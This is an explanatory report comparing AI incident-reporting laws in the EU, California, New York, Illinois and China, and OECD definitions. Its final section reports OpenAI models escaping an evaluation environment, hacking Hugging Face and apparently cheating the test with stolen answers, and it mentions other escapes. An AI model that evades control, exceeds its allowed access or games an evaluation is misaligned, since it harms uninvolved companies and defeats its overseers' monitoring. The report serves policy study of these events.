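# Common definitions and identifiers in mandatory reporting of AI incidents and training runs

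## What a reporting rule has to specify

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system does harm or comes close to it, such as when a coding agent deletes a company's files or a chatbot helps someone plan an attack. Laws in the European Union and in California, New York and Illinois require companies to report some of these events to a public authority. Some rules also impose duties when a training run, the process of fitting a model's parameters to data, uses more than a set amount of computation. Reporting duties are long established in aviation, medicine and nuclear power but new in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, which serves many tasks, as large language models do.

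A reporting rule has to specify who must report, to whom, what triggers the duty and how soon the report is due. It also has to specify what the report contains, how its contents are categorized, and which identifiers link it to a particular company, model or earlier event.

### The parts of a regime

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is a fairly typical reporting rule. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives its current text. The *reporter* is the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops the system, or markets it under its own name, for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists. The *recipient* is the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, of the member state where the incident occurred. That authority must then notify the European Commission. The *trigger* is a "serious incident", the Act's term for an incident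 or malfunction that leads to one of four listed kinds of harm.

The ordinary *deadline* is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days when someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which is sensible because few investigations end within two days.

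The American state laws specify the same elements differently. They require frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or begun to train a model above a computation threshold, to report a "critical safety incident". In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). In Illinois, the deadline is 72 hours, the same as New York's, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general both receive the report (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours in both California and Illinois.

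A reporting rule has to specify when the deadline period starts as well as how long it lasts. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Two firms could therefore report similar events weeks apart and both be on time, because one took longer to form that belief.

The recipient can vary even within one law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redirects some Article 73 reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This applies mainly where one company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office then forwards the information to a national authority. One event that affects users on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore be reported to several authorities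 under different reference numbers.

The remaining parts, which are fields, a taxonomy and identifiers, largely decide whether anyone can use the reports together. *Fields* are the blanks on the form: the date, the system, the harm, the suspected cause. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offered a form for Article 73, and the Commission has a separate one for general-purpose models. A *taxonomy* is the fixed set of categories used to sort the reports. An *identifier* is a code that refers to exactly one thing, such as a company, model, run or incident, in every report that mentions it. An official can read through ten reports without needing codes, but among ten thousand, nobody will notice that "the March release" in one report and a product name in another refer to the same model.

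Wei and Heim also divide reporting systems into seven dimensions, but theirs describe the institution around the report, such as whether reporting is voluntary, who learns the reporter's identity and what the recipient does afterwards. They leave aside the design of the form as operational detail.

### Reports after an event and reports before one

An incident report describes a past event, whereas a training-run report may be required before the model exists and even if nothing has gone wrong. The trigger is either an amount of computation or the developer's knowledge of what it is building. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. These notices give an authority a list of models that it can match to later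 incidents, provided that the incident reports correctly identify the models involved.

Some duties fall between these two. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that all three state laws require developers to send the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every quarter unless the parties agree otherwise. These assessments concern existing models but describe what might happen.

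Nobody is required to report to the public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects and classifies news stories from the web. A count drawn from these collections therefore depends on publicity and volunteers' effort as well as on the number of incidents, and it may fall only because journalists have moved on to other subjects. Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the information engineers would need to learn from a failure. The collections' great advantage is that they are independent of AI firms. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, which then come to light only when the people affected complain.

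### Why authorities pool reports

A single report lets an authority respond to a single event, and Article 73 gives it seven days to take appropriate measures. Authorities combine reports so that they can also count events to see whether harm is rising, compare firms and models, and detect patterns, such as one technical fault behind failures that looked unrelated. They also want to link events, for example to connect an incident in June to a near miss in March, meaning an event that almost caused harm. California's SB 53 depends heavily on such uses. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a means of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy.

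The pool can support these uses only as far as its data quality allows. Data quality has five aspects.

- **Completeness:** the events that meet the trigger actually reach the authority. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of them entered the US aviation regulator's systems. No comparable figure is possible for AI while people disagree on what belongs in the total. Detection sets a further limit, since a firm cannot report what it has not noticed. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.
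- **Accuracy:** the contents match the facts. Short deadlines work against this, which is why a regime needs a way to correct early reports.
- **Timeliness:** the report arrives while the authority can still act on it.
- **Freedom from duplicates:** one event counts once, however many parties report it. A second report of the same event can be valuable. In the wildlife data, air traffic staff supplied extra detail for about 7% of reports that had also come from other sources. But someone has to recognise the second report as a duplicate.
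- **Comparability:** like events produce like reports, whoever files them.

Comparability is the easiest of the five to overlook, because it can fail even when every firm promptly and truthfully files everything it believes the rule covers. The pooled figures can then be worthless.

The purposes of a reporting regime also affect how firms interpret it. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from past failures and holding companies accountable for them, and found few systems that do both, because the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* (2025) reports that the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 nonetheless names both early warning and accountability among its aims. A firm has a reason to read the trigger narrowly if it fears what an authority will do with a report, and a reason to file everything if it fears a penalty for failing to report. In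 Illinois, the penalty for a violation is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

### Three firms and twenty events

Suppose a rule requires firms to report "any event that seriously endangers people or property". Three hypothetical firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, run the same kind of AI agent, and each has the same 20 events in one year. Two events harm someone. Five are near misses, in which a person or a safeguard stops the agent just in time. The other 13 are hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet. For example, an agent obtains a password it should not have but never uses it.

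Alder's lawyers hold that an event seriously endangers people only if it causes harm. Birch's lawyers also include near misses, and Cedar's include both near misses and hazards. All three readings are defensible, and each firm complies with the rule as it understands it.

| Kind of event | Events at each firm | Alder reports | Birch reports | Cedar reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
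| Near miss | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hazard | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 7 | 20 |

The regulator receives 29 reports about 60 events. Cedar looks the most dangerous because it disclosed the most. It looks ten times as dangerous as Alder, although their records are identical. The regulator can't correct for this without knowing that Alder reports 10% of its events, Birch 35% and Cedar all of them, and it could calculate those rates only if it already had the full list of 60 events.

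The reports also overstate how often events cause harm. Harm occurred in 6 of the 29 reports, or 21%, which is twice the true share of 10%. Trends can be misleading too. If Alder hires new lawyers the following year and adopts Cedar's reading, the total rises 62%, from 29 to 47, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

The worst loss may be that the regulator can't see patterns across firms. If 4 of the 13 hazards at each firm trace back to one faulty software library, there are 12 cases across the industry. But the regulator sees only the 4 from Cedar, and reasonably concludes that Cedar has a problem.

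The regulator can still establish that each of the three firms had two events that harmed someone, because all three reported every such event. This works only if the form has a field that separates harmful events from the rest and the firms fill it in the same way. Such a field partly makes up for a vague trigger by letting the regulator filter out the extra reports, but it cannot recover the near misses that Alder never reported.

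The three firms might instead all see the same 20 events, because Alder built the model, Birch hosts it and Cedar sells the finished product. The 29 reports would then come from 20 events rather than 60. Without a shared incident identifier, a regulator counting the reports could tell only that they describe between 20 and 29 events.

### Which regimes apply in December 2026

Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers incident reporting, applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX and was not postponed with them. The postponed rules are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated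 products such as toys and lifts.

The reporting duty in Article 73 probably applies already but does not yet cover any systems. It falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until the end of 2027. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, treats the duty as applicable since August 2026 to certain AI in regulated products. However, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list high-risk systems among the matters on which enforcement began that month. The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus.

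Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach it since August 2026.

In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, which would include incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the disclosure and whistleblower duties for that date, so the start date for incident reporting is a little less certain. Federally, President Biden's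 Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and SB 53 are therefore the only two incident-reporting duties that clearly bind AI developers in December 2026.

| Regime | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | Applies formally since 2 August 2026; high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
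| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Notice of the most advanced models; serious incidents with them | Apply since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers; independent audits | Enacted; most provisions from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
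| US Executive Order 14110 | Large training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |

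## What counts as a reportable AI incident

Article 55 and SB 53, the two incident-reporting duties that clearly bind AI developers today, use different definitions of an incident. The EU definition is based on harm, such as a death or a power grid failure. California's law lists a few events, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and most of them count only if someone is hurt. Each law therefore covers some incidents that the other doesn't, including some deaths that are reportable only in the EU.

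### The OECD's vocabulary

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, supplied much of the vocabulary that later work borrows. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define five terms for it and label every one a draft. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm under at least one of four headings:

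- injury or other damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes finance and elections;
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" extends to financial loss and an organisation's reputation.

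A *serious AI incident* involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death or an irreversible breakdown of infrastructure. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The other two terms concern harm that has not happened. An *AI hazard* could plausibly lead to an incident, and a *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

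These definitions cover a broad range of causes, including misuse and failures that arise when several AI agents interact. Harm can occur before a system is released, for example when a developer infringes copyright in training it. Several minor incidents may add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide how severe an incident must be to count as "serious" and whether its rules should cover hazards.

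Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, together with risks that have not yet produced any event. Under its definition, an agent that a technician stops seconds before it wipes a hospital's records is a hazard, and so is a flaw in that agent that nobody has triggered. A law that required reports of all such hazards would therefore cover many untriggered flaws as well as near misses. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents in their working definition. So does the AI Incident Database, which, as Sidhu and colleagues note, accepts any alleged "near harm event".

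### The EU's "serious incident"

The OECD modelled its serious incident on the one in the EU's draft AI Act, so the definition in Article 3(49) of the final Act looks familiar. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
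- (c) infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

Point (c) omits the word "serious", which the OECD's version includes. If a hiring system unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity, this is a serious incident on a literal reading of the Act. Under the OECD's terms it is an incident, and whether it is a serious one depends on how grave the country considers it. The Act is narrower elsewhere, since it leaves out harm to communities and does not list labour and intellectual property rights separately. Point (b) covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a provider could fairly argue that it excludes a serious blackout that engineers repair by evening.

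Two reporting duties use this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems "placed on the Union market". Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, but sets no reporting deadline in days. The deadlines for these models come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The table compares the Code's deadlines, as act legal lists them, with those in Article 73.

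| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

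After the first report, a developer that follows the Code sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

The five-day limit differs from the others because it covers security breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). Developers that sign the voluntary code undertake to report any theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. But the code can't amend the Act, so a developer that hasn't signed could argue that a theft which has hurt nobody is not a serious incident. The Commission's best reply is probably that the theft of a model worth billions is itself serious harm to property, but that stretches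 the text, since the AI system did not cause the theft.

Article 55 applies to the provider of a *model*, the trained network, while the definition in Article 3(49) refers to an AI *system*, the product built around a model. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, connects the two by referring to serious incidents caused by the model's development or use. But the harm will often occur in another company's product, and the model's developer may hear of it late or not at all.

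### California's "critical safety incident"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events, which lawyers call limbs:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
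4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Two parts of the definition depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

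Read strictly, the second part requires that the catastrophe itself occur. A looser reading would also include smaller harm from the same sort of event, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that could have cost a billion dollars but cost two million. The word "materialization" favours the strict reading, since the risk that has to materialise is one of deaths or losses on the larger scale.

The law's threshold for reporting varies a lot with the cause of the harm, although CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), describes it as high. For theft and loss of control, any bodily injury is enough, so a developer would have to report a broken finger caused by a model that was out of its control. Deaths caused by a model's bad advice are apparently not reportable, however many there are, because ordinary error is not on the law's list of behaviours.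 The law also doesn't define "loss of control", so each developer has to decide whether an agent that ignored an instruction was out of control or merely unreliable.

The fourth part of the definition is the only one that does not require harm. A developer that finds its model disabling a monitor and hiding that it did so may have to report it, even if nobody outside the company has noticed. But the behaviour has to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that assessment too.

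SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time in its chapter on whistleblowers. There, an incident can involve any foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose model of any size, and the theft clause also covers "damage to, or loss of, property". This wider definition determines which employees have a role in managing such incidents and therefore qualify for protection, but it doesn't change the company's reporting duty. The legislature evidently knew how to write a theft clause that required no injury, and chose the narrower one for reports.

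New York and Illinois largely copied the narrower definition. New York's legislature first passed a version based on "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Listed events, such as the theft of model weights, also counted if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final text adopts California's definition instead. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* summarises the Illinois definition under the same four categories. The Illinois law generally takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to report incidents may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine lists it among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028.

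### Comparing the definitions

| Point of comparison | OECD incident | EU serious incident | Critical safety incident in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised or possible harm | Realised; possible harm makes a hazard | Realised; the Code of Practice adds security breaches | Realised, except where a model deceives its developer |
| Severity | Any harm under the four headings | Death or serious harm; any infringement of fundamental-rights law | Any bodily injury after theft or loss of control; otherwise catastrophic scale |
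| Causal link | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect | The theft or loss of control must cause the injury; for catastrophic risk, the model must contribute materially |
| System or model | System | System, though Article 55 binds the model's provider | Frontier model |
| Internal or public use | Both, including development | Article 73: systems on the market; Article 55: development and use | Both |

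As the last row shows, a model can cause a reportable incident even if its developer has never released it. California's form must record whether the incident was associated with internal use, and so must Illinois's, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In practice, the injury requirement excludes most internal failures, because a runaway agent inside a company is far more likely to damage data than to injure people.

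The phrase "placed on the Union market" in Article 73 excludes most events before release. The Act makes an exception for trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, where a serious incident must be reported to the national authority.

### What "indirectly leads to" covers

AI systems usually cause harm through decisions that people make using their output. For example, a doctor may give the wrong treatment after trusting a program that misread a scan. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act covers such cases because its definition of a serious incident includes those that lead to harm "indirectly". But it sets no limit on how many human decisions may come between the output and the harm. It is therefore unclear whether the definition still applies if the doctor would have made the same mistake unaided or ignored an obvious warning.

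The European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents, published on 26 September 2025, uses a misread scan as an example of indirect harm. It also defines "incident or malfunction" broadly. Its examples, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Almost any fault could qualify, so whether it is reportable depends on the harm and the causal link between the two.

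The final version was to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. But the guidance apparently remained a draft after the Digital Omnibus, which would make its readings provisional. It is also only for companies that provide or use high-risk systems, as A&O Shearman explains in *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Developers of general-purpose models work from the same definition under Article 55, but the draft doesn't interpret "indirectly" for them.

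Article 73 relaxes the standard of proof. A provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one.

California's causal language is stricter than the EU's. Theft or loss of control must result in the injury, and a catastrophic risk exists only where the frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The law also excludes risk from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form. If a model helps someone make a poison, the developer can argue that a textbook would have helped just as much. EU law gives providers no such exclusion, although they could still dispute the causal link.

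### When the deadline starts

The laws differ in how much must be known about an incident before the reporting deadline starts to run. In the EU, the period runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) becomes "aware" of the serious incident. The Act does not define "aware". California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which is also undefined. New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred or from facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has, whichever comes first, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois also uses reasonable belief.

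A hypothetical accident shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose all these rules are in force and an electricity company uses an agent built on a frontier model to run part of its grid. On 1 March the agent escapes the company's control and a line worker dies. The company knows at once that the agent was involved but does not tell the developer until 5 March. On 12 March the developer finds logs that support a reasonable belief that control was lost, and on 26 March its investigation confirms the loss of control.

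In the EU, a provider has to report a death as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, which in this case means 12 March at the latest. If the 10-day period starts when the electricity company knows, it ends on 11 March, the day before the developer finds the logs. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 15 March. In California, the deadline depends on what "discovering" means. It is 27 March if a reasonable belief is enough, and 10 April if the developer discovers the incident only when it confirms it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) supports the later date, since it describes California as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place.

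On that reading, the first report is therefore due about a month earlier in Europe than in California, only partly because the reporting periods differ in length. California's later starting point also gives developers an incentive to investigate slowly, since doing so gives them more time to report. The reasonable-belief standard reduces this incentive, because an authority can check the logs afterwards to determine when the facts were sufficient. Some incentive remains because a developer can avoid learning the facts by not opening the logs.

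In California, a developer must report an incident to the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer may amend its ordinary report if it learns more later.

### China's graded scale

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, brought its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents into force on 1 November 2025. The measures apply to network operators in general, including AI companies that operate networks. They define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or the data in it, whether the cause is an attack, a defect or a human error.

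The measures sort incidents into four grades, and operators have to report the upper three. An annex puts incidents with direct losses of 5 million yuan, or a leak of personal data about 1 million people, in the lowest reportable grade. The next grade begins at 20 million yuan or 10 million people, and the highest at 100 million yuan or 100 million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other companies have four hours.

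Two firms can agree on a grade more easily with numbers of this kind than with words like "serious". But the measures do not cover harms that nobody thought to count. For example, a death from a chatbot's bad advice does not fit them because it does not damage a network.

### Two test cases

In the first invented case, a man asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can safely take two medicines together. The chatbot wrongly tells him he can, and he dies. Under the OECD's terms, this is a serious AI incident because the use of an AI system led, at least indirectly, to a person's death.

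Article 73 probably does not apply, even after the high-risk rules take effect, because an all-purpose chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the company sells the chatbot as a tool for diagnosis, it may well be a medical device. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights, because device law already requires a report of the death. An authority would still learn of the death, but through a different system from other AI incidents.

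Article 55 does cover the case if the underlying model is classed as having systemic risk. Under the Code, the developer has 10 days to report, and must do so even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed to the death. But the developer has to learn of the death first, and the family may know only the brand name of an app run by another company.

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer has nothing to report. There was no theft, no loss of control and no deception of the developer, and the model did none of the things on the catastrophic-risk list. If 60 people died after the same answer, the developer would almost certainly still have nothing to report. It would also be unclear whether those deaths arose from a "single incident". Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, since nobody has settled how to count incidents when one model harms many people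 in separate conversations.

In the second case, intruders copy the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers, and months later nobody has found any sign that they have used it. Under the OECD's definitions, this looks like a hazard, and probably a serious one, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model for almost anything. It is hard to call it an incident, even though the developer has suffered a loss, because the AI system did not cause the theft.

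A developer that has signed the EU's Code has five days to report the theft. For a developer that has not signed, the duty to report depends on the strained argument about harm to property. Article 73 does not apply because no high-risk system has malfunctioned. In China, the theft would be reportable if direct losses reached 5 million yuan, but it is unclear how to value the loss of something the owner still has.

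The first part of California's definition addresses stolen weights, but it does not cover this theft because nobody has died or been hurt. If the thieves used the model to injure someone a year later, the theft would become reportable, and the developer would have 15 days to report it after discovering the connection. The state would have gone without a warning during the year when it was most useful. If the model had instead copied itself out by deceiving the developer's monitors, the fourth part could apply at once, without any injury, provided that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

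Other developers might hear of the theft before the state did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models. The agreement also covers vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, so it includes hazards that the state definitions leave out. How much the companies actually share is unclear.

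### Proposals to widen the definitions

Pressure to lower California's reporting threshold grew after AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026 and attacked outside companies. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events that developers must report, according to CalMatters. In November, his panel of experts proposed wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

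*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), Zaheed Kara's policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, recommends a broader definition under which mandatory regimes would cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for including near misses is strong when a failure reveals dangerous behaviour but happens to hurt nobody, because the engineering lesson is the same as if it had caused harm. However, "near miss" is hard to define in a way that includes an agent stopped at the last moment but excludes the thousands of small errors that developers correct every day. The OECD's word "plausibly" does not make that distinction.

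The proposed shorter deadline would not affect either of the two invented cases, because neither is reportable in California. The proposed duty to report near misses might cover the stolen model, if the drafters counted the theft as a near miss. The fatal medical advice would still not be reportable unless the legislature also required reports of ordinary malfunctions that cause death.

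## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Nobody was injured. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets and no other customer content. An AI system had attacked an uninvolved company without being told to, yet it is doubtful whether any AI law required OpenAI to report it.

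### The state definition, element by element

Only California's law was in force in July, but New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the analysis applies to all three. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with each of the definition's four parts. Three of them do not cover the breach because they require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. One of these is the part on loss of control, even though the agents were out of OpenAI's control in any ordinary sense.

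The remaining limb covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three elements that must all be present.

**Deception to subvert controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the evaluation with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the agents may instead have simply used every available means to solve the task, and bypassing restrictions does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account in August, the company had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. It is harder to argue that the models deceived OpenAI if the company could see some of what they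 did.

Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably happened **outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour**, as the definition requires. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws in a closed environment, and did not plan an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena's reading is probably the better one. OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking is designed to elicit hacking, but the behaviour in question is deception of the developer.

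**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and the modest damage at Hugging Face was far less than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The breach perhaps meets this element more clearly than they allow. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the breach involved both. Only the scale of the harm was missing, and a model that can break into one company uninvited might do the same to a power company. OpenAI could answer that it was already measuring this ability, so the breach did not show any increase in risk.

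Requiring all three elements makes a report unlikely even when none of them is clearly absent. Suppose a developer's lawyers estimate a 50% chance that the deception element is met, 80% for the evaluation element and 30% for increased risk. If the three are independent, the chance that the event is reportable is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%. These figures are invented, and the elements are probably related in practice, but a developer would not report the event if it reports only when it thinks a duty to do so is more likely than not.

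California likewise said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to a September report, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold by the end of November.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition is circular. An authority often can't tell whether an event involved deception or revealed a greater risk until it has the details that the report is supposed to supply. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary. It would not have to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, what the instructions encouraged the models to do, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether similar incidents had come before. The escapes in May show why the question about earlier incidents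 matters.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites both frontier developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents confidentially through California's portal. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the breach itself, but the state would still have had to decide whether it met the definition.

### California's lawsuit

California pursued OpenAI under older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), so the state does not need to prove that a critical safety incident occurred.

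In the complaint, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major laboratory has found. If the figures are right, the public knew of no more than about a third of the incidents. Under a reporting rule with a lower threshold, the state could have learned of the incidents as they happened, instead of having to open an investigation to get the count.

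One alleged incident took place on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No one was injured, so the loss-of-control limb does not cover this incident either.

### The EU definition

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires one of four harms, but not deception or a catastrophe. The breach killed nobody, and nobody has shown that it disrupted critical infrastructure. Intruders who take personal data could conceivably infringe fundamental rights, but the five datasets appeared to relate to hacking tests. Serious harm to property is the best candidate, if it includes the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in and that cost was high enough.

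Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think OpenAI's duty to report is unclear because the definition arguably excludes the attack. They note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. OpenAI has also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches probably covers attacks *by* a model as well as attacks *on* one, so OpenAI's voluntary commitment may have been clearer than its legal duty.

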